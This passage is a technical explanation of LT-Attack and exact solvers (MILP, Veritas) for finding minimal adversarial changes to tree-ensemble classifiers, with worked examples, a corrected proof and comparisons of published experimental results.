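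In the example, the clipped starting point just past (7, 6) changes x1 by 5 and x2 by 4, so the attack considers x1 first. Tree 3 bounds this feature, and its +1 leaf leads to just past (4, 6), at a distance of 6. The attack moves there and misses the neighbour at distance 5. Now x2 has the larger change, and changing Tree 2's leaf leads to the optimum. The attack makes two moves, as before, but searches only one tree for each.

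With early termination, the attack still stops only when no neighbour is nearer, because it searches all the other features if the first offers no improvement.

### Models with more than two classes

For models with more than two classes, LT-Attack uses Chen and colleagues' reduction to two classes. The second class is the one the model predicts at the starting point.

If the second class's sum is higher than the original class's, the model can't predict the original class, even if a third class has the highest sum. Every tuple with the desired score therefore gives a valid adversarial example if the attacker will accept any wrong class. An attacker who needs the model to predict one particular class would also have to check the sums of all the other classes.

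Comparing only two classes can make the attack reject a misclassified point. Suppose the sums at some point are 2 for the original class, 1.5 for the class at the starting point and 3 for a third class. The model predicts the third class, but the attack discards the point because 1.5 is less than 2. A run that starts from a point in the third class would accept it, so using starting points from several classes makes the attack less likely to miss a misclassified point close to the original input.

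## Where leaf-tuple search stops short of the optimum

LT-Attack found the optimum from (8, 7), but it can stop too early. Suppose the original input is again (2, 2) and the attack starts from (2, 8), where the trees give −2, +2 and +1, for a score of +1. Clipping moves the point to just past (2, 6), at an L1 distance of 4. Tree 2 is the only bounding tree there, and switching to its other leaf would make the prediction negative again, so the attack stops even though the optimal distance is 3.

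The optimal leaf tuple differs from this one in Trees 1 and 2. The attack could change either tree first, but it rejects both options:

| Trees changed | Score | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | +4 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | +1 | 3 |

Changing Tree 2 shortens the distance by 3 but lowers the score from 1 to −2. Changing Tree 1 raises the score by 3 but adds 2 to the distance. The changes help only when made together, but the attack changes one tree at a time.

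The attack also stops here under the L2 and L-infinity norms, because it moves only if the distance falls. Changing Tree 1 alone increases the L2 distance from 4 to 4.47 and leaves the L-infinity distance at 4. The ratio of the attack's final distance to the optimal distance is therefore 1.33 under L1, 1.79 under L2 and 2 under L-infinity.

For a run from a single starting point, the ratio has no upper limit. If the original input is (3.9, 2.9) and the attack starts from (3.9, 8), it stops just past (3.9, 6) for the same reason. That point is at L1 distance 3.1 from the input, while the optimum, just past (4, 3), is 0.2 away, so the ratio is 15.5. The ratio grows as the input approaches (4, 3).

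### What the attack guarantees when it stops

The final tuple can be worse than the optimum, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it is better than some tuples the attack never checked. Their theorem concerns the final tuple's nearer neighbours, which are the valid tuples that differ from it in one tree and whose boxes are nearer to the original input. When the attack stops, all of these neighbours have the original prediction, since otherwise the attack would have moved to one of them.

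According to the theorem, no valid combination of leaves from the final tuple and the nearer neighbours is both adversarial and nearer than the final tuple.

The successful run in the previous section shows how this works. At the optimum, changing Tree 1 or Tree 3 alone gives a nearer tuple, but both tuples have negative scores. By the theorem, changing both trees can't give an adversarial example either. It leads back to the original box, which has a score of −4.

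For the proof, let s be the score of the final tuple, signed so that a positive score means an error. Suppose some combination of the collected leaves is adversarial and nearer.

- The combination must differ from the final tuple in at least one tree, because it is nearer.
- Each of its new leaves comes from a nearer neighbour. That neighbour differs from the final tuple in only one tree, so it makes this change and no other. Any one of the changes by itself therefore gives a valid, nearer tuple.
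- Let g be the effect of each change on the score. The combination's score is s plus the sum of all the g values, and it is positive.
- Choose the changed tree with the largest g. If g is zero or more, s + g is at least s, which is positive.
- If the largest g is negative, all the others are negative too. Making only this change then gives a higher score than making all of them (or the same score, if it is the only change), so s + g is again positive.
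- In both cases, one change is enough to give a nearer adversarial tuple, so the attack would not have stopped.

The paper's proof chooses among all K trees instead of only the changed ones. An unchanged tree has g = 0, so if every change lowers the score, the proof selects an unchanged tree. "Changing" that tree leaves the final tuple the same, so the proof doesn't reach a contradiction. Restricting the choice to changed trees fixes this, and the theorem still holds.

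The guarantee can cover many more tuples than the attack checks. If ten trees each have one leaf that gives a nearer neighbour, those leaves and the current ones form up to 1,024 combinations. The attack checks only the ten that change a single leaf, and the theorem rules out the rest.

However, it does not cover the failure from (2, 8). Just past (2, 6), the only nearer neighbour changes Tree 2. The optimum also needs Tree 1's +1 leaf, but switching to that leaf alone increases the distance, so it is not in the collection. Every better tuple that the attack misses likewise has at least one leaf that, if swapped in alone, either fails to reduce the distance or conflicts with another tree's current leaf.

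Conflicts can leave no cases to which the theorem applies. In the four-tree version of the example, where two trees share the threshold at x2 = 6, the point just past (2, 6) has no nearer neighbours.

### How far the final tuples are from the optimal ones

Zhang and colleagues ran LT-Attack without its random noise on boosted models with ordinary training, and compared its tuples with the optimal ones from the MILP. They counted the trees in which the two tuples differ, both after the initial binary search and after the attack stopped. They also estimated a jump size, roughly how many trees would have to change at once to get from the final tuple to the optimum.

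| Dataset | Trees | Median difference at start | Median difference at end | Largest difference at end | Median jump at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| diabetes | 20 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| webspam | 100 | 56 | 16 | 36 | 4 |
| covtype | 160 | 23 | 9 | 67 | 6 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 62 | 23 | 125 | 8 |
| MNIST | 400 | 115 | 33 | 96 | 7 |
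| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 174 | 56 | 100 | 10 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 1,000 | 490 | 172 | 347 | 36 |

The attack reached the optimal tuple for every input in this comparison on the breast cancer dataset, and for at least half of the inputs on the diabetes dataset. On the larger models, it removed well over half of the initial difference from the optimal tuple, but typically stopped with 5% to 17% of the trees still on a different leaf.

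A large Hamming distance can come with a small loss, because it counts trees and ignores how far apart the boxes are. If 50 trees have thresholds on x1 between 4 and 4.1, moving x1 by 0.1 can change 50 leaves. On HIGGS, the median difference is 23 trees, yet the average L2 change without noise is .009, against an optimum of .007. Conversely, in the example ensemble, the points just past (7, 2) and (4, 3) differ in only one leaf, but their L1 distances from the input are 5 and 3.

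### Estimating the necessary jump

The jump size is more informative about why the search stops. In the failure from (2, 8), it is 2, because the attack has to change Trees 1 and 2 together. To estimate it for a trained model, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. List the trees in which the final tuple differs from the optimal one, in random order.
2. Give the first tree whose change improves the score its optimal leaf.
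3. Keep changing further trees from the list until the tuple is valid, adversarial and nearer than before. The trees changed so far form one jump.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no trees are left, and record the largest jump.
5. Try 200 random orders and keep the one whose largest jump is smallest.

The true jump size may be smaller than this estimate. The 200 trials may have missed an order with smaller jumps, or there may be a route with smaller jumps through leaves that belong to neither tuple. Even a search that allows jumps of the estimated size could stop short of the optimum, because it always moves to the nearest adversarial neighbour, which may not be on the route found in the trials.

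(The published pseudocode also never resets its counter between jumps. Followed literally, it would always return the full Hamming distance, so the reported figures must come from a version that measures each jump separately.)

On HIGGS, the median difference is 23 trees and the median jump is 8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that about three more iterations with jumps of 8 would probably reach the optimum for half of the test inputs. This seems optimistic, since the search may not follow the estimated route. These iterations would also be impractical to run. Any improvement must change at least one of the 13 or 14 bounding trees, but about a third of the roughly 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose eight of 300 trees meet that condition.

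On the larger models, the attack reduces the jump size proportionally less than it reduces the number of differing trees. On MNIST, the median number of differing trees falls from 115 to 33, but the median jump only falls from 8 to 7. For a typical MNIST input, there was therefore no known route of single-leaf changes from the starting point to the optimum. On diabetes, the median jump at the start is 1, so such a route exists for at least half of the inputs. These results suggest that trying a different starting point may help more than continuing from the same one.

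### Starting again from other points

In the example, a second starting point would probably be enough to reach the optimum. Five boxes have a positive score, and the attack reaches the optimum from all but the one with x1 at most 4 and x2 above 6.

This is why LT-Attack runs from 20 starting points, which it finds by adding Gaussian noise to the input, and keeps the best result.

How often a run from (2, 2) gets stuck depends on the width of the noise. If the noise is very wide, all directions are about equally likely. The 90 degrees of directions in which both features fall never lead to a positive score. Of the other 270 degrees, about 117 lead into the box where the attack gets stuck, so 43% of the runs fail. The chance that all 20 fail is about one in 20 million.

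When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the published pseudocode, only about one draw in 275 changes the prediction. Most of these successful draws land in the optimal box, so fewer than 1% of the runs get stuck. Narrow noise favours nearby boxes, but the search takes longer to find any adversarial example.

Restarts are less reliable when few starting points lead to the optimum. If only 1% do, 20 runs have an 18% chance of finding it. In the digit images, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves an input by an L2 distance of about 28, the same as the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The binary search removes most of this change, but its direction remains random across 784 pixels.

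Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of restarts by running LT-Attack and three black-box attacks with between 1 and 40 starting points on 50 test inputs per dataset. More starting points can give smaller changes, but the running time rises in proportion to their number. LT-Attack found small changes with only a few starting points.

The published code used the same random seed in every run, so it always generated the same starting points, which made the effect of luck hard to see. Bilstra (2021), in *FATE*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, noticed this, changed it, and ran the attack five times on each of eight boosted models. The standard deviation of the average L-infinity change was at most about 1.2% of its value.

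New starting points made little difference to LT-Attack's averages, even where those averages were above the optimum. On diabetes, its average was .0656 with a standard deviation of .0008, while the optimal average was .0627. Results for individual inputs may still vary much more than these averages.

### Starting from training data

The region-based attack starts with training points from other classes instead of random noise. Bilstra tested a similar idea on his own attack, which uses a fuzzer. Fuzzers normally look for software bugs by running a program on many randomly changed inputs. Bilstra translated the tree ensemble into C++ code so that the fuzzer could search it for adversarial examples.

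At first, the fuzzer started only from the original input. Bilstra then added ten nearby training points from other classes, and later also three points on the line between each of these and the input. The table shows the average L-infinity changes for 50 inputs per dataset:

| Dataset | Original input only | With training points | With points in between as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | .2841 | .2336 | .2303 |
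| diabetes | .0697 | .0745 | .0694 |
| ijcnn | .0713 | .0773 | .0632 |
| covtype | .0844 | .1014 | .0844 |
| HIGGS | .0562 | .0943 | .0706 |

The training points by themselves made the results worse on four of the five datasets. Bilstra suggests that they misdirect the fuzzer, because the model is usually well trained around them. Adding the points in between improved the results on all five, although on HIGGS starting from the original input alone still worked better.

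On MNIST, the training points instead raised the success rate. The fuzzer found an adversarial example for an average of 37.6 of the 50 images when it started from the original input. With training points it succeeded on all 50, but the average change was .9011, almost the full range of a pixel. The points in between reduced this to .3575.

LT-Attack's binary search already moves each starting point close to the border between the classes, so it should gain less from the points in between. Training data could still provide better directions than random noise. The fuzzer results don't show whether these starting points would help LT-Attack, because Bilstra did not test that combination.

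### Adding noise after the attack stops

The attack can also search at random around the point where it stopped, instead of restarting from far away. Zhang and colleagues change each coordinate with probability 0.1 to a nearby value drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If they find a better adversarial example within 300 trials, the attack continues from there.

Such a trial can move the point to new leaves in any number of trees at once, so it can cross a gap that single-leaf changes can't. To escape from just past (2, 6), it has to raise x1 by more than 2 and lower x2 at the same time. One trial in 100 changes both features. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 and the attack clips each new point to its box, about one trial in 8,800 reaches the optimal box, and 300 trials succeed about 3% of the time. Restarting works better here. In a model with 784 features, however, a trial changes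 about 78 of them on average, so it tests many combinations of feature changes that aren't possible in the two-feature example.

The noise helped considerably on the image models. These are the average L2 changes over 500 test inputs:

| Dataset | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .108 in .105 s | .072 in .243 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | .096 in .224 s | .073 in .400 s |
| HIGGS | .009 in .031 s | .008 in .037 s |

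On the two image datasets, adding noise closed about half of the gap to the optimum and roughly doubled the running time. With noise, LT-Attack also found smaller changes than the search that tries every leaf, which ran without added noise but took about ten times as long. The authors cited this comparison in their reply to a reviewer who had criticised the paper for not testing the parts of the method separately.

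### Larger neighbourhoods and random mutation

Changing two trees at a time would fix the failure from (2, 8) by letting Trees 1 and 2 change together. Trying every leaf would not fix it, because that search also gets stuck just past (2, 6).

Checking pairs takes much more computation than checking single changes, but an attack could save time by checking pairs only after single changes stop helping. The median estimated jump on the digit model is 7, so pairs would seldom reach the optimum directly, though they might find a nearer tuple from which the search could continue.

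Another reviewer asked about this trade-off, and Zhang and colleagues replied that distance 1 was enough to outperform other attacks. Their experiments support this, but an attack can outperform other approximate attacks without reaching the optimum.

Random mutation avoids the limit on how many trees can change. Bilstra also ran his method without the fuzzer, as a simple evolutionary algorithm. It starts from the original input, repeatedly makes random changes to several features, and keeps only the best adversarial example found so far. On diabetes, the version that ignores the model's internal structure matched the MILP's average of 0.0627, while LT-Attack averaged 0.0656. It took about 0.21 seconds per input, compared with 0.002 for LT-Attack.

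This advantage did not extend to the larger models. On HIGGS, the evolutionary algorithm's average change was .0077, about twice LT-Attack's .0037, and on MNIST it was .062 against .0246. The averages on MNIST 2 vs 6 are not comparable, because the evolutionary algorithm succeeded on only about 258 of the 500 inputs. Its average over those inputs was less than half of LT-Attack's.

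## How close the attacks come to the optimum, and how fast they run

Even with restarts and noise, LT-Attack stops above the optimum on large models. Most of the evidence on the size of this gap, and on how much time the attack saves, comes from the experiments Zhang and colleagues published with it in 2020. They ran the MILP to find the optimum and compared LT-Attack with four other approximate attacks.

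### The 2020 experiments

The experiments cover nine public datasets with 546 to 10.5 million training examples. Every feature is scaled to between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues had already trained the ordinary boosted models for their work on verification. These models have between 4 trees (breast cancer) and 1,000 trees (MNIST 2 vs 6), counting only the trees for two classes.

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, solved the MILP. Every method could use 20 processor threads. The averages for ordinary boosted models cover 500 test inputs, or the whole test set if it is smaller. The slowest methods ran on only 50 inputs.

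LT-Attack had four rivals:

- SignOPT sees only the predicted class. It looks for the direction in which the border between the classes is nearest, and uses only the sign of the estimated gradient to improve that direction.
- HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) also sees only the predicted class. It moves along the border and uses binary search to set the size of the change.
- Cube, the random search, sees the score. It pushes a few features at a time to the edge of an L-infinity ball around the input, which means changing each one by the full allowed amount.
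- Region search is the approximate attack of Yang and colleagues, which clips the input to boxes that contain training points of another class.

Region search is the only one of these that uses the structure of the trees. The experiments did not include feature tweaking or Kantchelian and colleagues' coordinate descent attack, so they provide little evidence about how LT-Attack compares with other white-box attacks.

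### Sizes of the changes

These are the average L-infinity changes for ordinary boosted models:

| Dataset | Optimum | LT-Attack | Cube | HSJA | SignOPT | Region search | LT-Attack ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | .222 | .235 | .530 | .256 | .258 | .247 | 1.06 |
| diabetes | .056 | .059 | .080 | .078 | .083 | .113 | 1.05 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | .065 | .097 | .143 | .277 | .480 | .963 | 1.49 |
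| ijcnn | .031 | .033 | .035 | .043 | .043 | .074 | 1.06 |
| MNIST | .014 | .029 | .056 | .117 | .195 | .983 | 2.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST | .013 | .028 | .038 | .065 | .155 | .607 | 2.15 |
| webspam | .0008 | .001 | .003 | .023 | .013 | .051 | 1.25 |
| covtype | .028 | .032 | .036 | .074 | .047 | .086 | 1.14 |
| HIGGS | .004 | .004 | .005 | .012 | .009 | .099 | 1.00 |

Of the five approximate attacks, LT-Attack finds the smallest changes on every dataset, but on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they are still more than twice as large as necessary. An attacker limited to changes of .02 per pixel would often succeed with the MILP and fail with LT-Attack.

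Cube comes second on seven datasets, although it only tries random changes and does not use the trees' thresholds. It does badly on breast cancer, where its changes are the largest of any attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that it has no theoretical guarantee and can be unreliable.

Region search scores .983 on MNIST, almost the full range of a pixel. This is probably because 400 trees divide the space so finely that the box around a training image leaves each pixel little room. An image of another digit usually has some white pixels where the original is black, so clipping the original to that image's box still changes at least one pixel almost completely, and L-infinity measures only the largest change. The breast cancer model has just four trees and therefore larger boxes, and region search comes second to LT-Attack on it.

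### Running times

The MILP's running time depends heavily on the number of splits, because each distinct test and each leaf adds a variable. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* counts the splits in models trained with the same settings. The next table combines those counts with the L-infinity times per input. For models with more than two classes, the count is two classes' average share of the splits.

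| Dataset | Features | Splits for two classes | MILP | LT-Attack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 10 | 72 | .013 s | .001 s | 13 |
| diabetes | 8 | 282 | .084 s | .002 s | 42 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 4,270 | 6.60 s | .007 s | 943 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 784 | 10,666 | 28.7 s | .222 s | 129 |
| webspam | 254 | 11,875 | 27.5 s | .051 s | 539 |
| MNIST | 784 | about 12,100 | 375 s | .237 s | 1,582 |
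| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | about 18,600 | 15 min | .370 s | 2,473 |
| covtype | 54 | about 36,300 | 10 min | .038 s | 15,737 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 73,613 | 52 min | .036 s | 87,167 |

The MILP's time rises almost steadily with the number of splits. LT-Attack's time depends more on the number of features, which limits how many trees it has to search in each iteration. The speed-up is therefore largest on the HIGGS model, which has many splits and few features. On the MNIST 2 vs 6 model, which has few splits for its 784 features, it is only 129 times.

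On the two smallest models, the MILP takes less than a tenth of a second, so there is little reason to accept an approximate answer. On the largest, it takes most of an hour per input. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* similarly reports that the exact attack takes up to an hour per example, depending on model size.

LT-Attack is also faster than SignOPT, HSJA and Cube on every dataset. It is about 19 times as fast as Cube on MNIST and 24 times as fast on HIGGS. Region search is faster than LT-Attack on breast cancer, diabetes and MNIST 2 vs 6, but it slows down with more training data and takes about 55 seconds per input on HIGGS.

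Programming language might explain part of LT-Attack's lead, since the three black-box attacks run partly in Python. To reduce this effect, Zhang and colleagues gave these attacks a fast C++ version of the model. On Fashion-MNIST, the C++ predictions took 73% of the running time for SignOPT and Cube and 57% for HSJA. Even if the rest of the code took no time, SignOPT would need about 3.2 seconds, Cube 4.0 and HSJA 1.0, compared with 0.37 for LT-Attack.

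HSJA's running time is less certain. It averages 28.7 seconds per input over 50 MNIST inputs in the main results, but is listed as 1.8 seconds in the paper's introduction. The researchers note that the running time fluctuates.

### Other norms and other models

Zhang and colleagues also tested L2 and L1, models trained to resist attacks, and random forests. The robust models come from a training method that prepares each split for the worst L-infinity change up to a set size. The table gives LT-Attack's ratio to the optimum in each case:

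| Dataset | Ordinary, L-inf | Ordinary, L2 | Ordinary, L1 | Robust, L-inf | Robust, L2 | Robust, L1 | Forest, L-inf | Forest, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| diabetes | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.55 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ijcnn | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
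| MNIST | 2.07 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 2.33 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| webspam | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| covtype | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HIGGS | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

On the ordinary image models, LT-Attack does worse under L-infinity than under L2 or L1. Ties may be part of the reason, because the L-infinity distance falls only when all the pixels that share the largest change move closer to their original values, and changing one tree's leaf rarely moves them all. Under L2 or L1, moving any one of them closer reduces the distance.

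The norm also affects the MILP's speed. On MNIST, the MILP takes 375 seconds under L-infinity but 32.5 under L2, while LT-Attack takes about 0.24 seconds under both. LT-Attack's speed-up over the MILP therefore falls from 1,582 times to 134 times, only because the exact problem is easier to solve under L2.

It is less clear why the image models have the highest ratios. The number of trees that must change together does not fully explain it. In the experiments without noise, the median estimated jump to the optimum was 7 trees on MNIST and 8 on HIGGS, yet LT-Attack comes much closer to the optimum on HIGGS. The number of features may matter more. A change can be spread across an MNIST image's 784 pixels in many ways, and a search that moves one tree at a time may settle on a poor one.

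**Robust training.** On MNIST, robust training lowers LT-Attack's L-infinity ratio from 2.07 to 1.07 because the optimum itself is 19 times as large, .270 instead of .014. The average distance between the attack's result and the optimum grows slightly, from .015 to .020, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that the attack gets closer to the optimum in absolute terms.

Under L1, the ratio on MNIST rises from 1.65 to 2.33. The training method may explain this. The model was trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to .3, so an attack usually has to change some pixel by nearly that much. Under L-infinity, every other pixel can then change by the same amount without increasing the distance, so many leaf tuples are about equally good. Under L1, each of those changes adds to the distance, so the choice of pixels matters much more.

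The highest L-infinity ratio on a robust model is 1.43, for a tenth dataset from Bosch production lines. LT-Attack takes 0.213 seconds per input on this dataset, compared with 237 seconds for the MILP.

On random forests, LT-Attack comes very close to the optimum, with L2 ratios between 1.00 and 1.07. The MILP is also much faster on forests than on boosted models. On MNIST 2 vs 6, it takes 0.071 seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees but 2.52 seconds for a boosted model with the same number and depth of trees. LT-Attack takes 0.045 seconds on the forest, which is only 1.6 times faster than the MILP, and finds changes 7% larger than necessary. Most users would prefer the exact answer in this case.

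These forests therefore seem easier for both methods. They are also less accurate than the boosted models, at 90.7% against 98.0% on MNIST and 74.5% against 87.7% on covtype. Less accurate models may leave more inputs with scores close to zero, where changing a few leaves is enough to flip the prediction. This is a guess, and it does not fit MNIST 2 vs 6 well, where the forest's optimal L2 change is slightly larger than the boosted model's.

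### How precise the ratios are

Dividing the rounded averages in the first table reproduces every ratio in it, so the ratios are no more precise than those averages. The rounding matters most where the changes are small. On HIGGS, both averages are .004, which could be anything from .0035 to .0045 before rounding, so the true ratio could be as high as 1.29. On webspam, .001 divided by .0008 gives 1.25, but the true ratio could be as high as 2. The MNIST ratio is more reliable, with a true value between 1.97 and 2.19.

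A ratio of 1.00 on HIGGS therefore does not show that LT-Attack found the optimum. Under L1, where the averages are larger (.016 and .013), the ratio is 1.23.

Rounding also limits the comparison for the forests. Under L2, LT-Attack's average change and the optimal average are both reported as .066 for Fashion-MNIST, so LT-Attack's changes are at most about 1.5% larger than the optimum on average. For webspam, both are reported as .003, so LT-Attack's could be as much as 40% larger.

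A second problem is that the two averages in a ratio often cover different inputs. Under L-infinity, the MILP ran on only 50 inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS, while LT-Attack ran on 500. If those 50 were easier or harder to attack than the rest, the ratio would be wrong.

On the robust ijcnn model, most of the apparent gap between LT-Attack and the MILP in the larger experiment probably came from the choice of inputs. LT-Attack ran on 5,000 inputs and the MILP on 1,000, and their average L2 changes were .030 and .025, a ratio of 1.20. In a smaller experiment on the same model, both methods ran on 500 inputs, and their averages were .048 and .046, a ratio of 1.04.

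The L2 ratios for ordinary boosted models are more dependable, because the MILP completed all 500 inputs on every large dataset except HIGGS. They are 1.67 for MNIST and 1.49 for Fashion-MNIST. The L1 ratios are also based on equal numbers of inputs, but only 50.

Averaging before dividing can also hide large relative errors on inputs that are easy to attack. Suppose the optimal changes for two inputs are .01 and .19, and an attack finds changes of .03 and .19. The ratio of the averages is 1.1, although the attack's change for the first input is three times as large as necessary. The average of the two ratios is 2.

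### What the speed-up compares

The MILP's running time includes proving that no smaller change exists. LT-Attack does not prove this, so the speed-up compares running times for two different results.

In many MILP runs, the solver may find a good or even optimal solution long before it can prove that no better one exists. A fairer test would record when the MILP first finds a change as small as LT-Attack's. It could also give both methods the same time limit and compare what they find.

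Some users only need to know whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed distance. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, point out that this is potentially much easier for an exact solver than finding the smallest change. For their own search, they turned off the solver's preprocessing and set it to prioritize finding any valid solution.

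LT-Attack can settle that question only when it finds an example. With an L1 limit of 3.5, the failed run from (2, 8) on the example ensemble would find nothing, but an exact solver would find the optimum at distance 3.

Adding a verifier gives LT-Attack's result a lower bound, which makes the comparison with the MILP more equal. Zhang and colleagues ran verifiers on the same models but did not add up the times. The next table does so for five cases:

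| Model and norm | Lower bound | Optimum | LT-Attack | Time for both bounds | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity | .011 | .014 | .029 | 9.6 s | 375 s |
| MNIST, L2 | .013 | .043 | .072 | 7.1 s | 32.5 s |
| MNIST, L1 | .013 | .207 | .341 | 5.7 s | 56.8 s |
| HIGGS, L-infinity | .002 | .004 | .004 | 13.2 s | 52 min |
| robust Fashion-MNIST, L-infinity | .075 | .078 | .098 | 13.7 s | 29 min |

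The speed-up falls from 1,582 to about 39 on MNIST under L-infinity, and from 87,167 to about 240 on HIGGS. On MNIST under L2, the speed-up is less than 5, and the bounds are so far apart that the MILP's exact answer is well worth the extra 25 seconds.

For most of the image models under L-infinity, the verifier comes closer to the optimum than the attack does. On the robust Fashion-MNIST model, the verifier's lower bound is about 4% too low, while LT-Attack's change is about 26% too large. On the robust MNIST model, the attack is slightly closer, with an average of .298 against an optimum of .278 and a lower bound of .255. The verifier is much further off under L1 and L2 on MNIST, and its L1 bound is one sixteenth of the optimum.

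LT-Attack's speed-up over an MILP solver may also depend on the number of threads, and might be smaller on a single thread. LT-Attack can divide its 20 starting points among 20 threads because the runs are independent. An MILP solver has to share results between different parts of its search, so extra threads may help it less.

### Later measurements of the gap

In 2023, *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* repeated the attacks with the 2020 settings, using the same robust models. On three of them, LT-Attack again came close to the MILP:

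| Robust model | Norm | MILP | LT-Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | L2 | .132 | .133 | 1.01 |
| ijcnn | L-infinity | .022 | .023 | 1.05 |
| ijcnn | L2 | .025 | .026 | 1.04 |
| HIGGS | L-infinity | .009 | .010 | 1.11 |
| HIGGS | L2 | .014 | .015 | 1.07 |

The ijcnn ratios are close to the earlier ones for equal numbers of inputs and well below the 1.14 and 1.20 from the larger experiment. The HIGGS ratios are again imprecise because of rounding, and the MILP ran on only 50 HIGGS inputs.

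The 2023 results can't confirm the ratios on the image models, because most of the MILP's examples did not fool those models. Under L-infinity, the ordinary MNIST 2 vs 6 model still classified 69.3% of the MILP's examples correctly, and the robust Fashion-MNIST model classified 97.7% correctly. Every example from LT-Attack fooled both models.

The paper suggests that trees with more splits make it harder for the MILP to find a solution. Rounding seems a more likely cause, because a solver that finishes should not return a point with the original prediction, even on a hard problem. The optimal point lies just past one or more thresholds, and if the margin is too small, rounding can put the stored number on the wrong side.

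These failures distort the averages, because the paper includes only successful examples in them. On the robust Fashion-MNIST model, the MILP's average change is .104, larger than LT-Attack's .096, even though the MILP is supposed to find the smallest change. The MILP's average appears to come from a single image, judging by its success rate.

### Newer exact solvers

The speed-ups from 2020 also depend on the exact method. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* introduced a faster one called Veritas, which finds the highest score that any input within a given distance can reach. It works as follows:

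1. Keep only the leaves whose boxes come within that distance of the input.
2. Build combinations by adding one leaf per tree, and drop any whose boxes conflict.
3. For each partial combination, add its leaf values to the highest compatible leaf value in every remaining tree. This total is an upper bound on the score.
4. Always extend the combination with the highest total, and stop when it has a leaf from every tree.

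The result is exact because no other combination has a higher upper bound than the one found. If the score of that combination is positive, its box contains an adversarial example within the tested distance, and otherwise none exists. Repeating the search at different distances narrows down r*.

Suppose an attack on the example ensemble starts at (2, 2) and can move an L-infinity distance of up to 2.5. It can reach both leaves of Tree 1, only the −1 leaf of Tree 2, and the −1 and +1 leaves of Tree 3. Starting with Tree 1's +1 leaf gives an upper bound of 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, while starting with its −2 leaf gives −2. Veritas extends the first combination with the −1 leaf of Tree 2 and then the +1 leaf of Tree 3, and stops with a score of +1 without having to extend the second. At any distance up to 2, Tree 1's +1 leaf is out of reach and the highest possible score is −2, so r* is 2.

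Veritas can also stop early and still give useful bounds. The highest total among the unfinished combinations is an upper bound on the best possible score. To get complete combinations sooner, Veritas can give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours combinations that are nearly finished. It then raises the weight in stages to improve the result.

According to its paper, Veritas finds exact solutions more often than earlier verifiers and is orders of magnitude faster. If it were 100 times as fast as the MILP on the HIGGS model, LT-Attack would be about 870 times as fast as Veritas there, compared with about 87,000 times as fast as the MILP. This is only an illustration, since a real figure would require running LT-Attack and Veritas on the same model and hardware.

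Later experiments show that computing the optimum for many inputs has become practical on medium-sized models. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) used Veritas to find the closest L-infinity adversarial examples for about 60,000 inputs. They ran 500 inputs for each combination of eight datasets, three kinds of ensemble and five rounds of training and testing, on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The models had 20 to 100 trees, well below the 300 in the 2020 HIGGS model.

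*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* speeds up attacks by reusing work across inputs. It builds on the MILP and Veritas, and describes Veritas as the faster of the two. Each method only has to find an adversarial example within a chosen distance, under a time limit. Exact methods are therefore now used to run attacks, as well as to provide a slow reference for approximate ones.

Adding trees still makes exact search much harder. On a housing dataset with only eight features, Devos and colleagues counted 62,248 valid leaf tuples for an ensemble of six trees, 173,826 for seven and 385,214 for eight. The count more than doubled with each added tree, though a solver can skip most of these tuples.

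Gerlach and colleagues measured how running time changed with the number and depth of trees, using random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. They solved the MILP with SCIP, an open-source package, on a single processor core. The running time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both. Using a tenth as many trees made their search from 10 to more than 1,000 times as efficient.

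The practical limit depends on the question being asked as well as the size of the model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) reports that a framework combining MILP with a logic solver scales to ensembles of 800 trees, but it tests how sensitive a model is to changes in its inputs and does not look for the smallest adversarial change.

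## Attacking many inputs of the same model

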